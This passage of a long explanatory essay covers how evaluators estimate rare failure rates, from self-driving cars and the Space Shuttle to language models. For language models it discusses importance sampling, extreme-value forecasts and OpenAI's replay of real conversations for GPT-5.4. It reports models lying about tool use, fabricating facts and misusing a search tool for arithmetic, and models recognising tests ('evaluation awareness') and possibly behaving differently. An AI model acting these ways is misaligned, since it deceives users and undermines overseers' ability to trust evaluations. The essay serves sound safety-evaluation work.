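*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers an evaluator who starts out 90% confident that such a monitor fails on at most about one in nine billion decisions. About 900 billion decisions without a failure raise the evaluator's confidence in a slightly looser limit to 95%. If the monitor then fails once, restoring that confidence requires about ten billion more failure-free decisions if the evaluator ignores the type of failure, but about ten trillion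 if the evaluator accounts for it.

The difference arises because the worst prior can now include the possibility that a good monitor gives false alarms but almost never misses a danger. A single miss would then be strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. The figure of ten trillion assumes that each type of failure occurs at a rate of at least one in 10¹⁵ decisions. If the evaluator can't justify a minimum rate for each type, no number of clean decisions will restore their confidence.

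Ignoring the type of failure made the evaluator a thousand times too easy to satisfy. When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. The type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. They assume throughout that analysts can tell successes from failures.

They also found that when evaluators doubt that the decisions are independent, worst-case confidence first rises as clean decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run could also come from an unreliable monitor operating through a long stretch of easy conditions.

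### Self-driving cars

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) applied the standard confidence calculation to road deaths. In the United States, 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, and Americans drive nearly three trillion miles each year, which gives a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, which is the figure the rule of three gives.

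Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. They imagined a manufacturer that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An evaluator who is 90% confident before road testing that the cars meet this target needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

The calculation is easiest to follow in odds. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An evaluator who starts at 9 to 1 needs the clean miles to roughly double the odds, while one who starts at 1 to 9 needs them to multiply the odds by 171. An evaluator who starts at even odds, undecided between a car that is 100 times safer than human drivers and one that is slightly worse, needs 273 million clean miles. That is almost exactly RAND's figure, although RAND used no prior.

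By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) counted just over 220 million at the end of March, so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July. Whether those miles count as a clean record depends on the number of deaths. In its headline comparison, Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had. It includes crashes regardless of fault, so a death would count even if a speeding driver had hit a stationary robotaxi.

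A single death would change the answer a lot. The table applies the formulas above to 271.3 million miles and gives the confidence that the death rate is no higher than human drivers' rate in 2013.

| Belief before road testing | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 95% | 79% |
| 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer, worst case | 99.4% | 0.002% |
| 10% confident that the cars are 100 times safer, worst case | 68% | below 0.0001% |

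The collapse in the second row comes from Zhao and colleagues' assumption that even a car with a perfect driving system would have at least one fatal crash per 10¹⁵ miles, for instance because a tyre might burst. After a death, the worst prior puts all the good cars at that minimum rate. A death within 271 million miles would then be nearly impossible for a good car, so the evaluator must conclude that the tested car is bad. Getting back to 95% would take about 1.6 billion miles with no further deaths. If the minimum were one fatal crash per 10¹² miles, it would take about 920 million miles.

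The miles may also not represent the use the decision-maker has in mind. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, whereas the national death rate covers all roads. A new software version or a new city raises a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues considered an evaluator who has accepted one version after 69 million clean miles and is 99% confident that the next is at least as safe. The new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If the evaluator is only 80% confident, the new version needs about 170 million, far more than the first did. The evaluator had direct grounds for believing that the first version met its target, but has only a comparison with the first as grounds for believing that the second does.

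### Is the prior another declared number?

A critic could object that testing was supposed to replace the developer's opinion of its own system, but the result now depends on an arbitrary number, such as somebody's claim that they were 90% confident beforehand. This objection is strongest for catastrophic failures. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that the rate of catastrophe is below one in ten trillion uses, the target in the running example. After 10,000 clean trials, the evaluator's confidence that the rate is even below one in a million could still be as low as 90.1%, nearly all of which they had before the tests.

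However, leaving out the prior doesn't solve this. A decision-maker who reads a 95% upper confidence bound as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below that bound is in effect using a uniform prior without having chosen it. Littlewood and Strigini found that Bayesian and classical methods usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the evaluator starts with very strong beliefs, so they insisted that such beliefs must have a scientific basis.

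Zhao and colleagues suggest how an evaluator might estimate, before testing, the probability that a system has no dangerous faults. The evaluator could look at similar systems that passed the same checks, find the share that turned out to be free of dangerous faults, and lower that figure somewhat to allow for poor data. Other people can then check the estimate. Zhao and colleagues think such an estimate is more realistic for a simple backup system that brings a car to a safe stop than for the neural network that drives the car.

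When there is too little history to count, evaluators can use a structured procedure to ask experts for their judgements, as was done in a large study of nuclear accident risk. Salako and Muhammad (2026) say these procedures are meant to make judgements open and repeatable, not to discover a true prior. They recommend recalculating the result for every reasonable starting belief. If the decision stays the same, nobody has to settle on an exact number. The Waymo calculation would fail this check at a 95% threshold because, with no deaths, the result ranges from 68% to 99.4% depending on the starting belief.

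A decision-maker who hears "90% confident" can therefore ask which earlier systems the figure comes from and how those systems performed. Even a candid answer may be hard to judge. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so they can't say how much a good record with one should count in favour of the next.

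## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them to occur?

Tests without failures provide little information about very low failure rates, and a prior adds only what the evaluator already believed. Researchers have recently developed methods that get more information from each trial. Some make failures more common and then correct the estimate for the increase, while others measure how close the system came to failing. Each method relies on an assumption to make up for the missing failures, and if that assumption is false, more trials of the same kind may not reveal the error.

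### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is an old statistical technique for rare events. The evaluator makes an altered version of the model that fails much more often, collects its answers, and gives each failure a weight that undoes the exaggeration. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives the answer *x* to a query, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the altered model gives the same answer. After *k* answers from the altered model, the estimated failure rate is

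(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *h* is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so an evaluator with access to both versions can calculate *p* and *q* by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the answer.

Suppose the altered model fails once in ten answers, and each failing answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from it as from the original. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model will contain about 100 failures, each given a weight of 1/1,000 to correct for this difference. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. An evaluator would need a million answers from the original to see as many failures.

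In practice the saving is much smaller, because the ratio varies from one answer to another. A failing answer that is only ten times as likely from the altered model as from the original has a weight of 1/10, as much as a hundred of the others combined, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original does, so every weight would equal the failure rate and one answer would be enough. But building that model would require already knowing how the original fails.

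Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to their 313 harmful questions, using five models. Over 10,000 samples, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. To estimate the rate of harmful answers to each question, the researchers adjusted each model's internal activations so that it refused less often, then reweighted the answers. This method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it could estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

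They checked the method against 10,000 direct answers per question and left out the questions for which direct sampling found no harm. The check therefore provides little evidence of the method's accuracy at rates far below 1 in 10,000. The method also produces much lower estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one question, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

### When the altered model fails differently

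Importance sampling requires that the altered model can give every failing answer the original can. Angell and colleagues guarantee this in principle by mixing some of the original model into the altered one. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. A single estimate can still be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original has.

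Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, each with a rate of 1 in 20,000. The altered model produces one kind constantly but the other no more often than the original does. In about 95% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second kind won't appear, and the estimate will be half the true rate. In the other 5%, it will appear, usually once and with a weight of 1, and the estimate will be about ten times too high. The estimate is correct on average across repeated tests, but an evaluator who runs the test once will almost always report too low a rate and won't be able to tell from the data.

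The estimate also applies only to the exact wording tested, so even a precise estimate can be a poor guide to what users will encounter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For the question with the rate of 5 in a trillion, one rewording raised the estimated rate for Phi-4 to 1.5 in 1,000. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. On a subset of 100 questions, with 100 attempts at each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original questions and to 61% of the riskiest rewordings.

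An automated judge decides which answers count as failures, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that the judge misses. Their method also requires access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) extends the approach to a model acting as an agent and trains the altered version without examples of the failure.

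### Sampling the inputs that cause failures

Evaluators can also apply importance sampling to the inputs and leave the model unchanged. Kim and colleagues found that most failures on some school maths problems came from a single number in the question, and they used this clustering to run fewer tests. They draw versions of a problem at random, note which names and numbers appear in the failures, and draw those more often in the next round. After several rounds, they estimate the failure rate from a sample that favours these inputs, weighting the failures to correct for the oversampling. If they draw an input ten times as often as random sampling would, a failure on it counts a tenth as much.

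The more strongly failures cluster, the fewer runs the method needs compared with random sampling. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, it needed 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another, it needed about 4 times fewer when the final answer was the most common of four attempts, and 16 times fewer when it was the most common of 16, because voting makes the clustering stronger. The estimates were precise enough to separate models that look equally good on ordinary benchmarks. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time.

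The paper's title refers to "five nines", or 99.999% reliability, but Kim and colleagues measured failure rates mostly between 0.1% and 0.01%, which is three to four nines. They excluded combinations of model and problem that had too few failures to check the estimates. The method also has to find some failures by ordinary sampling first, because a round with no failures leaves the choice of inputs unchanged.

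This assumes that the early rounds have found all the important clusters. Kim and colleagues keep drawing some inputs at random, so a missed cluster can still turn up later, but if it doesn't, a single estimate will usually be too low. Their inputs were also variations on a few templates, with a known list of values for each blank, and nobody has such a list for everything users might type.

### Extrapolating from a less safe version

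*Logit-path extrapolation* assumes only that the overall failure rate changes smoothly between a less safe version of a model and the version of interest, whereas reweighting requires the altered model to produce the right failures. The evaluator blends the two versions' word probabilities in varying proportions and measures the failure rate for several blends that fail often. The evaluator then plots the logarithm of the failure rate against the proportion and extends the resulting line to the safer model.

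Reichherzer and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Qwen3-8B that they fine-tuned to compare secret codes securely. It fails if it writes a plain comparison, because the time this takes can reveal something about the secret. Both the base model and the fine-tuned version fail so rarely that 2,000 runs usually find nothing. The researchers therefore continued the path in the opposite direction, past the base model. For each possible next word, they calculated

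log *p*(α) = log *p*(base) + α × [log *p*(base) − log *p*(fine-tuned)] − a constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Positive values reverse the effect of the fine-tuning, and failures become common. A line through four such measurements came within a factor of about 2.5 of the directly counted rates for both models, with 87 times fewer runs. The researchers concede that such an extrapolation would normally count as reckless and that part of its success was luck.

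Their own method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), needs failures from only one value of α. For each failing answer, the evaluator can calculate how quickly its probability changes as α changes. The average of these rates over all the failures estimates the slope of the line, and the same set of about 1,000 runs also gives a point on it. With the same number of judged answers, ALE's median error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line through four points.

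Small errors in the slope matter because the line is extrapolated a long way. In one set of runs at α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. If the fine-tuned model's true rate were 1 in 100,000, a 10% error in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of about 2.6.

The evaluator must also choose the right value of α. If α is too high, nearly every answer fails, so the failure rate can hardly rise further. This makes the line too flat and the estimate for the safer model too high. ALE chooses the value by measuring how far the model's answers have moved from those of the base model, which doesn't require judging the answers. The estimates are sensitive to this choice. When the researchers took the measurement one unit of α above the chosen value, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count.

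ALE estimated 41 failure rates that were also counted directly, and 37 of its estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. The lowest rates were about 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure by direct sampling. For 29 of the 41, the model had to complete a single line of code, and most failures took the same form. For the other 12, it wrote whole functions, which can fail in several ways. The table compares ALE's extrapolation with importance sampling on the same set of answers for six of these 12. Each estimate is shown as a multiple of the direct count, so 1 would be perfect.

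| Direct count, per 10,000 | Failing programs that also appeared in the amplified samples | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 1.9 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling did well when the amplified model failed in the same ways as the model of interest. In the first three rows, the two models mostly failed in different ways, and the estimates were off by a factor of 11 to 77. The second and third rows come from a task in which the program must read a file without running any malicious code hidden in it. A typical failing program used an unsafe function to read the file, but every failure in the direct counts for these two rows used the safe function and failed the test because it didn't handle an error properly. The extrapolation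 was close in one of these rows and eight times too low in the other, so the close result may be partly due to chance.

An evaluator can't tell in advance which row applies, because the second column requires the direct count that the method is supposed to replace. Reichherzer and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates, since they depend on different assumptions. A large gap suggests that at least one estimate is wrong, though close agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

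The 37 out of 41 result warrants caution for other reasons too. The researchers scored only rates for which direct sampling had found at least five failures, all for versions of one model on short coding tasks. They also added a rule that ALE gives no estimate if more than half the amplified answers fail, but they did so after counting the failures for the one pair of models it excludes. Without the rule, ALE would have overestimated that pair's two rates by factors of 11 and 71.

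### Sampling only the original model

Some methods split a rare event into stages instead of using altered models. If a failure requires passing six stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance, its probability is one in a million, but an evaluator can estimate each stage's probability from a modest number of trials. At every stage, the evaluator drops the trials that didn't pass and copies those that did.

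Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a related idea in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They pause the model at intervals while it writes many answers to the same prompt, and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then continue more answers from the groups that seem more likely to fail and fewer from the rest. Each answer has a weight, and a group's total weight stays the same when they copy or drop answers in it. Every word comes from the original model, so the estimate is unbiased however they form the groups.

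The method assumes that an unfinished answer contains signs of whether it will end in failure. If that is false, the estimate remains unbiased but becomes less precise than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. Their best grouping used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later, and it made the method as precise as direct sampling with about twice as many samples. With the toxicity score alone, the method was only as precise as direct sampling with 0.38 times as many samples, and with random groups, 0.18 times. Random grouping also gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Even with the best grouping, the estimates from separate runs varied by more than the failure rate.

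A twofold gain is much smaller than the 10 to 20-fold gain from importance sampling, but the method's samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues collected samples and then lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure. The true failure rate under the new definition was 2.9 in 10,000. Their method's estimates from the old samples were mostly within 2% of this, while importance sampling gave 1.2 in 10,000 because its altered model had concentrated on failures under the old definition.

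*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations. It estimates the probability that a very small model will choose a particular next word, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Parulekar and Liu report that at these rates, importance sampling over inputs often returns zero because it never finds an input that triggers the word. A rival method avoids zeros by recombining parts of the activations as if they were independent, but it tends to overestimate. The splitting method assumes that a fitted formula describes the activations well even in extreme cases, and its estimates are biased if the formula doesn't. Which method ranks best depends on how heavily the score penalises underestimates.

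Outside evaluators often have no access to a model's weights or activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses and uses a second language model to generate the prompts. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. These estimates apply to deployment only if users write prompts similar to those the second model generates.

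### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A deployed system will receive queries more dangerous than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst of them will be. Each test query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model refused when the evaluator tried it. The highest of these probabilities provide most of the information about what a larger set of queries will contain.

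The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with quantities such as the highest flood in a century. For a query with a probability *p* of a harmful answer, Jones and colleagues define a risk score

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. They assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the fraction of queries with a score above ψ falls in a straight line:

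log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

To see what the line implies, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 2 in a billion chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 4.5 in 100,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has halved, from 20 to 10. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 0.7% chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 an 8% chance. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answer.

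Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the same hundredfold increase as in the running example. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest.

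A factor of ten is a large error for a decision-maker, and the typical error over all the forecasts was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Many of the true probabilities were extremely small, partly because the researchers mostly measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, and the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5.

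Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than the probability of one exact sentence. They randomly split their 7,725 reworded questions, and the estimates for 30% of them closely predicted the highest risks among the other 70%. This was an easier test because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and contained rewordings of many of the same questions.

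All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, because scoring the millions or billions of queries needed to check forecasts beyond that would cost too much.

### When the forecasts are too high or too low

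*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) derives the sources of error in these forecasts mathematically. Random sampling tends to make the forecasts too high. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a 1-in-1,001 query and the tenth riskiest as about a 1-in-100 query. Because the queries are drawn at random, however, the riskiest is on average a 1-in-1,780 query and the tenth riskiest a 1-in-105 query, when averaged on the logarithmic scale that the method uses. The ten riskiest queries therefore cover a wider range of rarity than the method assumes, so it overestimates how quickly risk rises as queries become rarer. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only about a third of their forecasts were too low.

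The true relationship may also be curved. The forecast will be too high if risk rises more slowly than the line among the rarest queries, and too low if it rises faster.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test misses a whole kind of query. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The line describes only the kinds of query in the test, so the forecast can be far too low even if the line fits the test data well.

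An earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* said that forecasts are typically too high and that this error favours safety. The later version includes a test on real chatbot prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. The researchers measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which the researchers chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. The test used only one dataset and a crude measure of harm, but it shows that evaluators can't treat the upward bias as a safety margin.

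If a model's behaviour on common queries provides little information about its behaviour on a rare kind, no method can reliably forecast one from the other. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model, by fine-tuning it on many sets of inputs so that the risks of its worst inputs lie on the line used for the forecast. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

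Making a model more predictable doesn't necessarily make it safer. In one version of the password experiment, the researchers left out a safeguard that blocks changes that would raise an input's risk. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, that probability fell sharply. The training also needs risk scores for sets of inputs as large as the deployment. The researchers tested it only on the kinds of input used in training, and it offers no assurance about kinds of failure missing from those inputs.

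## How far have declared rates missed what happened later?

Researchers mostly checked those methods against larger tests. A harder check is to declare a failure rate before release, then count the same failures in real use. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, which it released in ChatGPT in March 2026.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations that users had with the previous model, cut each off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. The share of replies showing each kind is the declared rate. After release, the same grader examines the new model's replies to real users.

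For GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5.2 and compared the results with about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. They registered a first set of forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a final set after the release, on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team also applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

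The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over the three releases, the rates for nine kinds of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, got 7 right. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the usual test 9 times, which is little better than guessing.

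The forecasts were also roughly the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to reach here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

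The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

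Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than an assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common kinds, and the simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been excluded.

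The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, a decision-maker doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

Five of the 20 failure-rate forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five underestimated how often users would encounter failures.

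### The largest miss

Calculator hacking, the misuse of the search tool for arithmetic, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that it would become more than six times rarer with GPT-5.4, falling to 17 cases per million replies. Instead it became three times as common, at about 350 per million, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Sampling error explains little of the gap. The researchers' forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so it corresponds to about three cases after subtracting the half case that the Jeffreys prior adds. Three cases in 200,000 give a two-sided 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, and the observed rate is eight times the top of that interval. The observed rate is based on about 250 cases in 700,000 conversations, so its own interval is only 31 to 40 per 100,000. If calculator hacking had occurred at the observed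 rate in the replayed conversations, the researchers would have found about 70 cases.

To find out why the forecasts missed, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference from the observed rate had to come from the replay environment, such as tools that responded differently. Comparing this replay with the original forecast showed that the change in users' conversations would have put no forecast off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the replay environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight.

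Williams and colleagues suspect that most of this error arose because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's live system, a difference they have since corrected. The users' messages, which are the usual concern with distribution shift, were close to perfectly representative. More replays would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error caused by the software.

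Even a correct rate may become wrong later. The researchers found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, weekly rates varied more within the life of one model than between successive models. OpenAI changes the instructions it gives a model after release, so some of this variation may come from these changes and some from the users.

Tools matter even more for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. An unreleased model can't safely repeat those calls on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge model shown one real and one simulated session initially mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from chance, when the simulator was also given access to the original session, the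 code as it stood at the time and records of similar tool calls. The researchers used this method to forecast misbehaviour by GPT-5.5, but they don't report how accurate those forecasts were.

### Models that recognise a test

A declared rate can also be wrong because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*. Ordinary evaluations are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from several standard evaluations as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

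The researchers also read the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 remarked that it was in an alignment evaluation 26.8% of the time in a set of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in the replays. It considered how somebody might be overseeing or grading it in 62% of its reasoning in those tests, compared with 0.12% in real use.

These figures don't measure how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, but they do mean that a clean record from an ordinary evaluation may come from a model that knew it was being tested. No upper confidence bound accounts for that. Replaying real conversations removes most of the problem, but it did not prevent the error over calculator hacking, which was unrelated to whether the model suspected a test.

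### What replays can't reach

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, so a simulation of a million would have less than a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance, as importance sampling does. But if a new model has abilities or tools that its predecessor lacked, users' old conversations may never prompt the model to use them.

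The team also searched the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and found none. They concluded that no unlisted kind was more common than about 1 in 35,000. This limit is looser than the 1 in 230,000 that the rule of three would have given, because they assumed that the search was sure to notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. The only evidence about how well the search works is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was fairly common.

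Because outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat results correctly showed which would misbehave more often. Sheahan and Carroll, who tested five models, found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two messages from the user, so these conversations provide little evidence about long tasks with many tools.

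### The Space Shuttle

OpenAI could compare its forecast with the outcome because calculator hacking happens hundreds of times in a million replies. For catastrophes, there may be only one or two outcomes to compare, and they may come too late. The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle before *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

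The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

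The 24 safe flights were too few to settle the disagreement. After 24 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 11.7%, or about one flight in nine. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and 99.98% if the managers were right, so the record was only 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate.

The losses were far more informative than the safe flights. Losing a Shuttle on the 25th flight, after 24 safe ones, was about 790 times as likely at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100 per flight as at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and had lost two in 135 flights by the last one in 2011. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers'. The 95% interval for the loss rate runs from 0.18% to 5.2%, and even its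 lower end is 180 times the managers' figure.

Suppose that before the first flight, an observer thought the managers were 1,000 times as likely to be right as the engineers. The odds would have been almost even after *Challenger*, and about 260 to 1 in favour of the engineers after all 135 flights. This calculation treats every flight as a trial of the same system, although NASA redesigned the boosters after *Challenger*. People also remember the Shuttle because of its accidents, so this one badly wrong estimate doesn't show how often such estimates are wrong.

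Better evidence was available before the accident. Feynman cited a count by the range safety officer, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Engineers had since fixed some early design faults, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and a rate slightly below 1 in 100 was possible with special care. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets. NASA officials set the count aside because it came from unmanned rockets. For a manned vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

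Earlier flights had also shown warning signs that a count of losses leaves out. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, although the designers had never intended any erosion. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

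The definition of failure had also shifted. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Some of the Shuttle's main engines had cracked blades, but someone arguing that the engines were safe counted only a blade that broke completely. By that narrower definition, no engine had failed.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

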